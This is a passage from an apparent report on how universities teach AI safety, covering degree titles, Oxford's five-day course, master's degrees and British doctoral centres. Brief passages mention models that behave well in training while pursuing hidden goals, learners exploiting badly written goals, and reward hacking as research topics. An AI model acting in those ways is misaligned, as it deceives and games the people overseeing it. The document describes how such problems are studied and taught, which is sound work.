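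Defenders of a safety degree could also answer that computer science is narrow too, since a computing student may study neither security nor policy. But combining departments is difficult in practice. The University of Maryland's *UMD to Launch 2 Bachelor's Degrees Exploring Technical, Human Dimensions of AI* (2026) announces an arts degree with specialisations that include ethics and law, policy and governance, and a separate science degree about building AI systems. Although both include courses from across the university, Maryland decided that it needed two degrees to cover the human and technical sides adequately.

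### Titles that go out of date

Graduates keep the title of their degree for decades, but technical titles can date quickly. Morgan State University in Maryland has turned its bachelor's degree in cloud computing into one in AI, according to *HBCUs Lead the Way in the Year of Agentic AI* (2026). Graduates of the old degree presumably learned plenty that is still useful, but their degree has a title the university has since dropped.

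China has seen the same turnover on a much larger scale. Chen (2026), in *大学专业调整不是简单的“加减法”*, reports that Chinese universities added about 10,200 undergraduate programmes during the five-year plan that ended in 2025, and closed or stopped admitting students to about 12,200. These figures cover every subject, and universities drop programmes for many reasons, but turnover on this scale makes it hard to assume that a new major will be permanent.

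Slow approval makes the problem worse. Michael Horn, who teaches at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, warned in the Los Angeles Times that a course may be out of date by the time a university has written and approved it. According to *UCSB computer science department to offer undergraduate major in AI* (2026), the designers of UC Santa Barbara's AI major first submitted their proposal in autumn 2024, the academic senate approved it in January 2026, and teaching was due to begin in the 2026–27 academic year. A student who starts then and takes four years will graduate in 2030, almost six years after the proposal.

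Departments can update the courses within a major much faster than that, so a slow start need not leave students with outdated material. The major's name is harder to change. Carnegie Mellon has used "artificial intelligence" without trouble since 2018, but that name covers a whole technology. "AI safety" is narrower and has already proved less stable. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name that year. Both changes were political and reveal little about the quality of the research, but an eighteen-year-old choosing a degree title still has reason to consider them.

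### Does the field have settled knowledge to teach?

Another objection is that AI safety is pre-paradigmatic and so has no agreed body of knowledge to fill a degree. The concept of a pre-paradigmatic field comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of shared achievements that show researchers which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. Students learn the paradigm largely from textbooks, by working through standard problems until they can recognise and solve new ones of the same kind.

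Kuhn thought that researchers cannot take much for granted before their field has a paradigm. His example was the study of light before Newton, when several schools had rival theories and each writer had to start again from the foundations. Nobody could have written a standard optics textbook in 1600, because there was no agreed theory to put in it. If alignment research is in a similar state, lecturers on a bachelor's degree would teach their own school's view as if it were established science.

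Harding and Kirk-Giannini lend this objection some support, because they find no consensus on which topics belong to AI safety. They still call it a discipline, by which they mean a recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study a common subject. This is a much weaker condition than having a paradigm. They also argue that a discipline's boundaries have stronger effects once departments, journals and funding bodies adopt them, which adds to the risk that a premature degree would entrench the wrong boundaries.

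The usual reply is that people already teach AI safety successfully and that a textbook exists. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024. It begins with catastrophic risks and the basics of AI, then covers the safety of individual systems, safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics, collective action problems and governance. A lecturer could fairly easily build a term's teaching around it.

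That answers the claim that nobody can organise the material, but it does not show that researchers agree on it. One author can write a textbook for a divided field, and Kuhn would have expected each school to produce its own. Safety engineering is a good example. Hendrycks gives it a chapter, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini regret that people increasingly regard AI safety as a branch of it. The two positions are compatible, but a department planning a degree would have to decide whether to give safety engineering a week, a course or a year.

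The objection also assumes that a degree needs a paradigm, but many respectable degrees lack one. Kuhn left open whether parts of social science had acquired paradigms at all. He noted that students in the humanities and social sciences read original works alongside their textbooks and meet competing answers to the same problems. A university could teach AI safety this way, with students reading the strongest papers on each side of a dispute. They would learn less routine problem-solving than physics students do, but might be better prepared for a field that has not settled its problems.

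China's catalogue of majors formalises the same compromise. Its "basic" majors generally have fairly mature foundations and stable demand, while its "special" majors meet particular economic or social needs. The ministry classes artificial intelligence itself as special, so a government can evidently approve a degree in a subject without deciding that the subject is mature.

AI safety also has many settled techniques, even if researchers disagree about what those techniques will achieve. A course can already teach the correct ways to fine-tune a model, measure how often it refuses a request, and calculate a confidence interval for the result. Filling most of a three- or four-year degree with such techniques is harder, because they overlap so much with machine learning and statistics. The objection that the field is pre-paradigmatic therefore has some force against a full major but very little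 against a single course.

### One course inside an ordinary degree

A university can teach a lot of material in a short course, as Oxford did over five days in October 2025. According to the timetable in *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025), students had three hours of lectures each morning from Monday to Thursday and a three-hour laboratory session each afternoon. Friday was for guest speakers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

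On Monday, students studied the alignment problem, including the possibility that a model behaves well in training while pursuing another goal. In the laboratory, they used grid worlds, simple simulated environments, to see how a learning system can exploit a badly written goal or learn the wrong one. On Tuesday, they studied methods for aligning and evaluating current models. The practical work covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and constitutional AI, which uses written principles to guide training.

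Wednesday's subject was interpretability, and the exercise was activation patching in a large language model. Suppose a model completes one sentence with "Paris" and a similar sentence with "Rome". The researcher copies some of the model's internal values from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to "Paris", those values probably carried the information about the city. The researcher can repeat this in different parts of the model to work out where it stores and uses that information. Thursday's subjects were governance, economics and security, with a practical session on policy.

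The course assumed that students already knew probability, optimisation and machine learning, and could train a basic neural network in Python. A second-year computer science student might struggle with that, but someone near the end of an AI major should manage. To pass, students had to take part in the laboratory sessions and write a 1,500-word report on one way alignment can fail, due the following Monday.

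All Oxford students could attend the lectures, which the organisers planned to record. Only doctoral students from the university's centre for autonomous intelligent machines and systems could take the laboratory sessions, and only they were assessed. An undergraduate could therefore hear about activation patching but not practise it under supervision. The course is evidence that a university can teach this material in a week. Barez gives no attendance figures and does not evaluate what students learned or did afterwards, so the course is not evidence that such teaching produces researchers.

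Its staffing is encouraging, though, because one lecturer, three teaching assistants and a handful of guests ran the whole course. A guest from a company can give a talk without leaving their job or supervising a student for three years. A full degree would need many more of these people for much longer.

Full-term courses have more time for research. The Oxford course had 12 hours of lectures and 12 of laboratory work, whereas a course that met for three hours a week over a 12-week term would have 36 hours of classes, with time between them for reading and projects. Berkeley taught a graduate course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence as early as 2018, and Stanford has offered an introduction to AI safety. At Harvard, computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate-level course in autumn 2025. His students posted accounts of the classes and of their own experiments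 on the web forum LessWrong, and public work like this could help a student more than the grade.

A single course also avoids most of the objections to a major. Students still take their other mathematics and computer science courses, and their degree certificates don't say "AI safety". A student who dislikes the course has spent only one term on it. But a course often depends on one enthusiastic lecturer and may disappear if that person leaves for a job at an AI company. It also does little for students who then want a supervisor and a longer project, unless the department can offer them a dissertation on the subject.

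A minor would fill some of that gap and let a university test demand before committing to a degree. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) did this in digital humanities. It opened a minor in 2011 with room for about 25 students a year, and the minor grew to more than 200 students before the university opened a department and a bachelor's degree in 2026. That expansion required professors to move part of their appointments, along with the funding. A university could assemble a minor in AI safety from one new course like Oxford's, a supervised project, and existing courses in machine learning, computer security and public policy.

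## Taught master's degrees in AI safety, evaluation and governance

Master's students have already studied another subject for three or four years, so the objection to specialising at eighteen mostly does not apply to them. A one- or two-year degree is also a smaller commitment for a university than a bachelor's. But universities have done little to teach AI safety itself at this level. They have been much more willing to create master's degrees in AI governance and ethics, which mainly prepare people for jobs outside research.

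### Florida's planned degree in AI safety

The University of Florida is developing what it calls the first interdisciplinary master's in AI safety. According to the university's *Education*, the degree will take two years and consist of three graduate certificates of three courses each, followed by a final project with a company. The certificate in socio-technical systems covers the ethics of new technologies and their social, political and environmental setting. The Safe AI certificate covers technical and philosophical foundations, from risk assessment to building systems that engineers can prove safe. The AI Governance certificate covers how organisations, countries and international bodies control AI.

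The university describes the certificates as stackable, which normally means that a student can earn each one separately and later combine them into a degree. This could be the most useful part of the plan, because a working engineer might take only the Safe AI certificate, which is a third of the teaching, and the university could open one certificate before it had staff for all three.

The University of Florida has not published a start date or fee for its AI safety master's. New degrees there need several approvals. In 2023, the student newspaper *The Independent Florida Alligator* reported that the faculty senate had voted for another master's proposed by the engineering college, which then needed the trustees' approval. The AI safety degree would presumably go through the same stages. The *News* list published by the group behind the degree runs to March 2026 and does not mention an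 approval.

The existing master's in AI systems gives a rough idea of the cost. Fortune's *University of Florida* lists tuition of about $30,134 a year for out-of-state students. Two years at that price would cost about $60,000 before living expenses, though Florida residents would pay much less.

The Renwick Program, which the University of Florida set up with support from its alumni Glenn and Deborah Renwick, is developing the degree. Its director, Sonja Schmer-Galunder, trained in the social sciences and brings philosophy and anthropology to alignment research, according to the University of Florida's *Sonja Schmer-Galunder*. The university's *People and Contact* lists her colleagues, who come from computer science, anthropology, philosophy, law and medicine. The university has not announced which of them would teach the degree.

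Probably less than a third of the programme would train a technical researcher. Safe AI is the only clearly technical certificate, and even it includes philosophy. If each course carries three credits, as courses in the AI systems degree do, Safe AI would make up nine of about 30 credits. The final project might add three more, but the university describes it as a chance to turn principles into practice with a company, which could mean auditing a product or writing a policy.

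The AI systems degree may be better preparation for technical safety research. The University of Florida's *Degree Requirements* lists 18 credits of core courses, starting with machine learning, plus nine credits of electives and a three-credit project. Ivan Ruchkin, who sits on the degree's curriculum committee, teaches a course on making autonomous systems safer and more reliable, according to The Independent Florida Alligator's *UF engineering offers a master's in AI* (2026). A student who added Ruchkin's course and a safety project to the core courses would have more of the mathematics and programming that research contributors need, though their certificate would not mention AI safety.

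The planned degree could still suit an engineer who wants to run a company's AI risk team. That job requires an understanding of regulation and organisations as well as models, and few computer science degrees teach all three. But applicants who see "AI safety" in the title and expect to become alignment researchers could easily be disappointed.

### A diploma in AI evaluation

A programme based in Valencia comes closer to training researchers, although it is about a quarter the size of a master's. Its organisers describe it as the world's first academic programme in AI evaluation and the foundation for the first master's in the subject. The first cohort ran from February to May 2026.

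ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network in the Valencia region, awards the diploma, but no single university runs the programme. Valencia's technical university, UPV, names its professor José Hernández-Orallo as the driving force (UPV, 2026). He also directs research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to his website. Coefficient Giving is the donor, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American non-profit, handles the administration.

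ValgrAI's *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* describes a diploma with 150 scheduled hours, made up of 90 hours of online work, 20 of practical courses and 40 during a final week in Valencia. Students who pass earn 15 European credits, while a one-year European master's usually has 60. One credit normally represents 25 to 30 hours of work, including private study, so the diploma should take between 375 and 450 hours.

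Mason-Williams (2026), in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, gives a participant's account of teaching that drew on AI, statistics, the study of how people use computers, and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Psychometrics is useful here because models with the same benchmark score can fail in different ways. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One fails the 20 hardest questions, and the other fails 20 scattered among the easy and hard ones. A user can roughly predict when the first model will fail, but not the second. Psychometric methods estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of whoever answers it, so a researcher can tell these cases apart.

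According to the call for applications, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, students also work in small teams to design and carry out an original evaluation under expert mentors, aiming for publishable work. The final week includes workshops on evaluating whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The teachers are the most impressive part. They come from universities including Cambridge, Stanford and Princeton, and from the British AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. Much of the teaching is online, so they could contribute without leaving their jobs, as the guests on Oxford's five-day course did. A full master's would also need staff to supervise dissertations and mark exams.

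More than 600 people applied for the 40 places, an acceptance rate below 7%, so this kind of teaching attracts applicants. But Coefficient Giving paid for every place, and nobody knows how many people would have applied if they had to pay. A university would need to know that before opening a master's that depended on fees.

There is no evidence yet about what the first cohort did afterwards, and it would be unreasonable to expect much within a few months. Mason-Williams says the programme made him better at judging whether an evaluation measures what its designers intended. But he was already a PhD student in a doctoral centre for safe and trusted AI, and in the final week he presented research from a collaboration with Microsoft Research, so it will be hard to tell from his future publications what difference the programme made. The organisers rejected more than 560 applicants, so they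 should be able to compare their students with many who narrowly missed a place.

### Governance and ethics degrees

American colleges have been adding courses, certificates and master's degrees in AI ethics. Rix (2026), in *Colleges ramp up offerings to teach students to be AI ethicists*, reports that some are for students with little or no background in computer science. Such degrees are easier to create than degrees in technical safety, because a university can build them largely from its existing law, politics, philosophy and business departments and does not have to compete with companies for alignment researchers.

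Cambridge was early to offer such a degree, and its part-time master's in AI ethics and society took its first students in 2021. About 65 people now start in each cohort. Four people apply for every place, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*. The Leverhulme Centre developed and teaches the degree. Students come to Cambridge for four separate weeks and otherwise study online over two years, so they can keep their jobs.

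The four modules cover the history of AI, its ethical and social problems, governance, and research methods from subjects such as philosophy and the social sciences. Safety is one topic in the second module, along with privacy, fairness and human dignity. Students write about 15,500 words of coursework and then a 15,000-word dissertation, which counts for half the final grade. They meet their dissertation supervisor five times.

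Of the three British degrees, Cambridge's is the most certain to give students experience of individual research. That research is mainly in the humanities and social sciences, so a graduate might be ready to study why voluntary safety commitments fail, but would not have learned to test a model. Cambridge mostly expects its students to use what they learn in their own professions. Many come from technology companies, and others from finance, education, health or the public sector.

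Oxford's new MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence is a full-time, 12-month degree that should admit its first students in the 2027–28 academic year. The University of Oxford's *Lead the governance of AI* describes the degree's three parts. Students learn how AI affects legal and political systems and how governments try to control it. They also learn enough about machine learning and language models to apply existing tools to legal and political questions, though the university says it does not aim to make every student a computer scientist. Finally, they work in teams with mixed backgrounds to choose a real problem, such as poor access to justice, and develop a computational response to it.

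That project could teach students a good deal about how AI systems fail in practice, but it is closer to product development than to safety research. A team might spend months building a tool that helps tenants understand their rights without investigating any risk from AI. The University of Oxford's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders* says the degree will prepare policymakers, regulators and leaders. Further academic research is one of many possible next steps.

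Imperial College London's MSc in AI, Economics and Policy is mainly for recent graduates and people early in their careers. The university's business school and computing department will teach it jointly from September 2027. Students will start with an introduction to law, economics and programming, then take compulsory modules on the economics of digital markets, the regulation of algorithms, the law governing each stage of AI production, and responsible AI. Imperial's *Career impact* lists jobs such as regulation specialist, public policy adviser and competition economist, with a PhD as a further option.

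The electives make Imperial's degree harder to classify. Imperial College London's *AI, Economics and Policy* lists 20, of which students take six or seven. One student could choose machine learning, the mathematics behind it, reinforcement learning, language processing, generative AI and a module called Formal Methods for Safe AI, while another could choose marketing, digital assets, energy and finance.

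Imperial College London's *MSc AI, Economics & Policy* describes the formal methods module, which includes model checking. Roughly speaking, an engineer writes a rule in a precise logical language, for instance that a warehouse robot must never enter an aisle while a person is in it. Software then searches every state that a mathematical model of the robot can reach. If some sequence of events breaks the rule, the software returns that sequence so the engineer can fix the design. This is safety research with a long history in engineering, but it is much harder to apply to a large language model, because nobody can easily write down either the states or the rule.

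So a determined student could get a fair technical education from Imperial and use the individual summer project for safety research, though the university requires neither. Students can replace the project with an internship, which may suit future policy advisers better, since a placement with a regulator would give them some of the inside knowledge that governance employers want.

### From announcement to first graduates

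Both Oxford and Imperial were publicising their degrees by the summer of 2026. The University of Oxford published a job advertisement, *Senior Course Administrator in MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 29 July. Ethier (2026) reported Imperial's plans on 4 August in *Imperial Launches UK's First Master's On AI's Economic & Policy Fallout*. The lead time is the wait for the first students plus the length of the course.

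| Degree | Public by | First students start | First students finish | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial | 4 August 2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 | 13 + 12 = 25 months |
| Oxford | 29 July 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 | 14 + 12 = 26 months |

Oxford has given only the academic year, so October is an assumption based on when its teaching normally begins. The figures also leave out the time each university spent designing its degree. UC Santa Barbara took about two years from first proposing an AI major to starting to teach it. If a one-year master's took that long to prepare, its first students would finish about three years after the first proposal.

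MATS, which now runs three cohorts a year, would start about six cohorts in 25 months and could change its selection criteria each time. If the employers it interviewed are right, demand for junior technical workers may already be falling when the first Oxford and Imperial students finish in 2028. That would matter less for these two degrees than for a degree in technical safety, because few of their graduates will compete for jobs running experiments. Lawyers and regulators will also still need to understand liability, competition and administrative law, whatever models can do by then.

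As with an AI major, a university can update a degree's modules more easily than its title. Oxford plans to confirm its electives each year, and Imperial warns applicants that its curriculum may change. But neither can easily replace permanent staff or take back the career promises that persuaded students to apply.

Part of the delay will also affect every later cohort. Someone who applied to Imperial at the end of September 2026 will finish about 24 months later, and even someone who applies at the last deadline, in April 2027, will finish 17 months later. Cambridge's degree takes longer because it is part-time, so people who apply by its February 2027 deadline will finish about two and a half years later. Students with very short timelines might reasonably reject all of these degrees, but most people planning a career in regulation expect to use the degree for decades.

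### Fees and the people who can pay them

Oxford will charge British students £34,850 and overseas students £52,630 for the first year of its degree. The British government will lend a master's student up to £13,206. A British student would have to find the remaining £21,644 of the fee, plus rent and food for a year in Oxford, and would give up a year's salary. Anthropic, by contrast, pays its fellows a weekly stipend.

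Imperial opened applications on 20 August 2026, before it had set the fee or approved the degree. The first deadline was 29 September. Early applicants therefore spent time applying without knowing the fee, although they can still turn down an offer.

The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge and DSIT announce prestigious Sparck AI scholarships* describes a British government scheme that pays tuition and a living stipend, and gives students priority for placements at AI companies and government bodies. The scheme aims to support 100 people over its first four years. They can choose from many kinds of AI-related master's degrees, so only a few are likely to study safety.

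High fees restrict who enters the field. A talented person with no savings can join a fellowship that pays its participants, but a master's that costs £35,000 will often give that person's place to someone less able who can afford it. For the same money, a donor could pay one student's fees at Oxford or help pay for several places on a programme like ValgrAI's. Unless the Oxford degree is several times as useful, the donor should probably choose the shorter programme.

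Fees have an important advantage over donations because they recur. At Oxford's price, twenty British students would pay a total of £697,000 a year. The university would spend part of that on buildings and administration, but the rest could support several lecturers for as long as students kept enrolling. By contrast, ValgrAI's programme could close if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities. Oxford has already advertised a permanent job on its new degree, though for an administrator. If a safety degree created permanent posts for researchers, it would help the field even in years when few of its students went into research.

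This only works if the lecturers have time for research, and it gives the university a reason to keep admitting students whether or not there are jobs for them. A donor who funds a fellowship can shrink it when the job market is poor, but a department that pays salaries out of fees will find it much harder to admit fewer students. The risk is moderate for governance degrees, because their graduates can work for law firms, consultancies and many public bodies, but graduates of a fee-funded alignment degree would have far fewer potential employers.

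### Changing subject, changing country and proving it

The best reason to offer a taught master's is to help people move into the field from other disciplines. Oxford does not require a law degree, and Imperial teaches all its students introductory law, economics and Python at the start. A year is enough for a lawyer to learn how language models work and what regulators can demand of the companies that build them, but probably not to become an interpretability researcher.

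Visas give overseas students another reason to choose a degree. A full-time master's in Britain normally qualifies them for a student visa, and after graduating they can usually apply to stay and work for a limited time. This may matter more than anything in the syllabus to somebody who wants a job at a British institution and cannot otherwise move there. However, Oxford charges overseas students £17,780 more than British ones, and Cambridge's part-time students from abroad do not get this benefit because they enter the country as visitors.

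The value of the credential is more doubtful. A civil servant who has never heard of MATS will recognise a degree more easily than a recommendation from a MATS mentor, so a degree could help people who want to work in government or at large companies. But Oxford's and Imperial's degrees have no graduates yet, so employers have not had a chance to prefer them. Imperial says that employers increasingly want people who understand both AI and policy, as Ethier reports, but it gives no figures. Its business school's list of careers partners includes Amazon, Morgan Stanley, PwC and L'Oréal, but no AI safety organisation.

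Safety employers prefer good work and trusted recommendations to credentials, and a master's student would need to do a serious piece of research to earn them. Most of the degrees described here leave too little time for that. Imperial's project lasts one summer, about as long as the fellowship projects that employers already consider too short. Oxford's students work in teams, so a referee would also have to work out what each student had done.

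Florida's degree lasts two years, so it could give students more time for research. If the university cut the nine courses to six and used the second year for a supervised research project, students would have about nine months to find a question, make mistakes and try again. They would lose some of the breadth that makes the current plan interdisciplinary, and the university would need enough supervisors who do safety research.

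## Two British doctoral centres for safe AI

Britain has at least two doctoral programmes whose stated subject is safe AI. Their students normally pay no fees, receive a stipend and spend most of four years on research, so the programmes avoid the high cost and short projects that weaken the taught master's degrees. But they depend on large public grants, which commit a university to one theme for most of a decade.

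### How a doctoral centre works

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, chooses doctoral centres by competition. For the AI centres that opened in 2024, UKRI asked universities to propose a theme, show that the country needed researchers trained in it, and find 20 to 40 possible supervisors. Each grant lasts eight and a half years, which is long enough to admit five yearly cohorts and support the last of them through a four-year doctorate. UKRI expected each centre to admit at least ten students a year and 50 in total.

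Students research their own projects, as in any PhD, but they also take assessed courses together and continue the shared training throughout the degree. UKRI required every centre to teach responsible innovation, which includes thinking about the ethics and wider effects of research. Centres also had to offer students experience beyond their own projects, such as a placement with a company. Doctoral students with funding from elsewhere can join the training too. Centres call them "aligned" students, a term unrelated to AI alignment.

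The grant pays for fees, stipends, research expenses and the staff who run the centre, but not for professors' time supervising students or for university buildings. UKRI has to cover at least half the cost of each student it supports, and it strongly expected universities, companies and other partners to contribute.

In October 2023, UKRI announced £117 million of public money for 12 centres, an average of £9.75 million each, with a further £110 million from partners in cash or in kind. If the centre at York received the average and trained the 60 students it planned, UKRI would spend about £162,500 on each student over four years, or somewhat more than $200,000. Anthropic budgets about $125,000 for one fellow's stipend and computing over four months. The UKRI figure leaves out supervisors' salaries and the partners' contributions, but a doctoral centre does not look extravagant by comparison.

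UKRI's rules favoured applied subjects. Universities had to send proposals on the mathematical foundations of AI to a different competition unless the work had a clear application. A centre for alignment theory would also have struggled to attract outside partners, except perhaps AI companies.

### Safe and trusted AI at King's and Imperial

King's College London leads the older centre, the Safe and Trusted AI Centre for Doctoral Training (STAI CDT), in partnership with Imperial College London. Imperial's *Safe & Trusted AI CDT* (2019) announced the plan in March 2019, and the first students started that year. The centre belonged to an earlier round of AI centres, in which UKRI invested £100 million in 2018. STAI CDT says companies have committed more than £1 million to it.

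STAI CDT's *PhD programme* describes the centre's focus on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules explicitly. A symbolic program for prescribing drugs might contain the rule that a patient with a penicillin allergy must not receive amoxicillin. An engineer can read the rule, and software can check whether the program's other rules could ever combine to break it. A neural network trained on past prescriptions might behave the same way, but an engineer inspecting it would find only numbers. The centre argued that developers could verify explicit models, guarantee that solutions based on them were correct, and explain those solutions to users.

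Its definition of safety fits this method. King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019) calls a system safe when its developers can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, and trusted when the average user can have confidence in it. The centre has since changed "confidence" to "well-placed confidence", which is an improvement, because people can easily trust a dangerous system. However, a system can only behave correctly relative to some description of what it should do, and alignment researchers worry at least as much that this description will be wrong as that the system will fail to meet it.

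The centre planned to fund about 12 students a year. Meroño Peñuela, an academic at King's, advertised about 12 places for 2022, with four years of fees, a stipend at UKRI's standard rate plus a London allowance, and money for conferences. The fifth cohort had 20 students in 2023, according to STAI CDT, and 52 students from all five cohorts and the aligned group attended the annual retreat in July 2024.

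Students take technical courses in symbolic methods and receive training in philosophy, ethics and public engagement. They also do a group project with the centre's industrial partners and a hackathon on problems the partners helped choose. The partners also helped design the training, and they offer internships.

Students in a cohort can also organise events together, which would be much harder for a doctoral student whose department had no other safety researchers. In November 2022, PhD students from London universities ran a poster session on AI safety with the centre's support. The Long-Term Future Fund, a donor that supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for the prizes, according to Imperial College London's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022). Two of the centre's students then helped its directors organise a larger workshop in July 2023.

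### What the students studied

The STAI CDT website describes each student's project in a few sentences. It lists 11 students from the first cohort, 10 from the 2021 cohort and 12 more recent students. Their 33 projects divide by subject roughly as follows.

| Nearest subject | First cohort | 2021 cohort | Recent students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, safe reinforcement learning or mechanistic interpretability | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
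| Verifying or testing neural networks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Explanation, fairness or the safety of a particular application | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Other AI research | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The eight projects in the top row are probably close to the work of alignment teams at AI companies. Two students in the first cohort worked on value alignment, including the problem that people are inconsistent about what they value. Another used verification to distinguish safe from unsafe ways for a learning system to explore its surroundings. One recent student studies reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its designers score it, and two others work on mechanistic interpretability.

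The projects in the bottom row are much further from AI safety. One is about using language models to mark students' work and correct their grammar. A student outside these three groups works on fair division, a branch of game theory about how to share items among selfish people.

The sorting is crude, because a few sentences can give a poor idea of a thesis. For example, the website describes one student's project as last-mile delivery logistics in one place and as using argumentation to explain optimisation software in another. Only the second description is obviously connected to trustworthy AI. The recent group also includes aligned students, so the centre's grant did not pay for all of that work. Still, about a quarter of these students seem to have worked close to alignment research, or about a third if verification counts.

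### Where the graduates went

According to the centre's news pages, Patrick Henriksen became its first graduate in late 2023 with a thesis on verifying, training and repairing neural networks. Two later graduates wrote about the harms of AI systems in society and about how machines can recognise objects more as people do. Richard Willis, who studied cooperation between artificial agents, was due to start in June 2025 as a postdoctoral researcher on a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute.

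Willis's doctoral topic led directly to a research post funded by a government safety body, which is the kind of result that supporters of a dedicated programme hope for. But the centre had more than 50 students in 2024, and universities seldom publish news stories about graduates who left the field. These examples show that a student can move from the centre into safety research, but not how many do.

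The students' publications are slightly better evidence about their training, since outside reviewers judged the work. Seven students had papers at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Matt MacDermott, who began his PhD in safe reinforcement learning with a wider interest in alignment, shared a best paper award in 2023 for work on agents that forget what they knew. The centre evidently trained some capable researchers, though they may have succeeded partly because it selected strong applicants.

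Some students have taken further safety training outside the centre. Israel Mason-Williams, the aligned student who took the AI evaluation programme run from Valencia, also held a fellowship in 2025 from the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. In his case, a short programme supplemented a doctorate.

### A method chosen before large language models

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when four of the centre's five cohorts had already started. The most important AI systems were now very large neural networks, but the centre had promised to make AI safe mainly with explicit symbols and rules. Henriksen's subject illustrates how serious a problem this was.

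Suppose a neural network classifies road signs, and an engineer wants to know whether a small change in brightness could make it miss a stop sign. She could test a few thousand altered images, but the next image might still fool the network. A verifier instead tries to prove a statement about every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount ε:

score(stop sign, x′) > score(any other sign, x′)

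In a common type of network, each artificial neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network's calculation becomes linear and a standard algorithm can check it. If n neurons could be either on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, which is about a million for twenty neurons and a trillion for forty. Good verifiers can avoid most of this work by proving that many of the neurons never switch, but the problem still becomes much harder as networks grow.

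Large language models are enormous by this standard, and, as in model checking, it is hard to write down the rule. An engineer can say exactly what it means for a pixel to change by less than ε, but has no comparable formula for the difference between a helpful answer and a dangerous one. A proof that a model's output barely changes when its input does would also be little help if the model reliably gives bad advice.

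The centre partly adapted. Its symbolic focus was never as narrow as it sounds, because several students in the first cohort already applied logic to neural networks. None of the 11 first-cohort profiles mentions large language models, but three of the 12 recent ones do. Shahin Honarvar started in 2021 with a general project on testing machine learning systems, and in 2025 presented a method for testing language models that write code. Students also ran a workshop on language models as decision-makers at the 2024 retreat. A doctoral student can change topic within a year or two, even if the centre's official theme stays the same.

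The centre's leaders also changed their plans when they applied for more money. UKRI (2023) summarises their proposal for a successor, Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI. They still argued that symbolic AI was particularly well suited to safety, but the new students would also learn data-driven methods and how to combine the two. For example, a language model might propose a plan for a delivery robot, and a symbolic program would check each step against explicit rules before the robot moved. The rules would limit the robot's actions even if nobody understood the language model.

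UKRI invited 32 proposals to its final stage, including this one, and funded 12 others. The rejection is only weak evidence that the symbolic approach had failed. UKRI assessed new and existing centres together and gave its reviewers no information about the existing ones, so the decision was not an assessment of what the King's students had achieved. The centre still recruited for October 2024 and held a summer school for more than 60 people in July 2025.

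Other funders also still support formal methods. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists projects on verified machine learning and on the formal certification of AI agents. If that programme succeeds, some of the centre's graduates will have exactly the right training. Symbolic AI may therefore prove a reasonable bet, but UKRI and the two universities made that bet in 2019 on behalf of students who would finish as late as 2027.

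A university cannot easily undo such a choice, because it has already assembled dozens of supervisors with a particular expertise, and tenured professors of logic will not become specialists in language models when the field changes. Supervisors also tend to attract students who want to do similar research. The safest response is probably to define a centre by a problem rather than a method, so that it can include supervisors with competing methods from the start.

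### York and safety assurance

The University of York came closer to doing that. Its *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes the centre as the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to AI safety. The claim depends on the words "multidisciplinary" and "solely", since King's and Imperial had been training doctoral students in safe AI for five years when York's first students arrived.

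SAINTS is one of the 12 centres that UKRI funded in 2023. York planned to admit about 12 students a year, and its first cohort of 11 started in September 2024. In May 2025, after partners had offered more support, SAINTS CDT (2025) opened an extra recruitment round for that September. A centre can therefore grow somewhat between grants if its partners pay. The extra round invited computer scientists and sociologists to apply, and the centre's other disciplines include philosophy, law, economics, engineering and health sciences. Each student writes an 80,000-word thesis and spends time with one of the partners.

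The centre's subject is safety assurance, in which engineers write a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. York's proposal to UKRI gave the example of an AI system for cancer screening. A simplified safety case for such a system might develop as follows.

The hospital starts with a claim, for instance that screening with the AI system misses no more cancers than screening without it. Engineers divide this into smaller claims: the system detects cancers accurately, it does so for every group of patients, and doctors notice when it fails. They then attach evidence to each, such as a clinical trial or a study of how doctors respond to the system's mistakes. Finally, they write down the assumptions the evidence depends on, for example that the hospital's patients and scanners resemble those in the trial.

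York's centre concentrates on what happens after a system enters use, hence the word "lifelong" in its official title. The hospital may buy new scanners, or the developer may retrain the system on recent patients. Doctors who checked every result in the first month may check hardly any after a year without mistakes. Any of these changes can make an assumption in the safety case false while the case still looks complete. Somebody has to decide which changes to monitor, when to collect new evidence and when to switch the system off.

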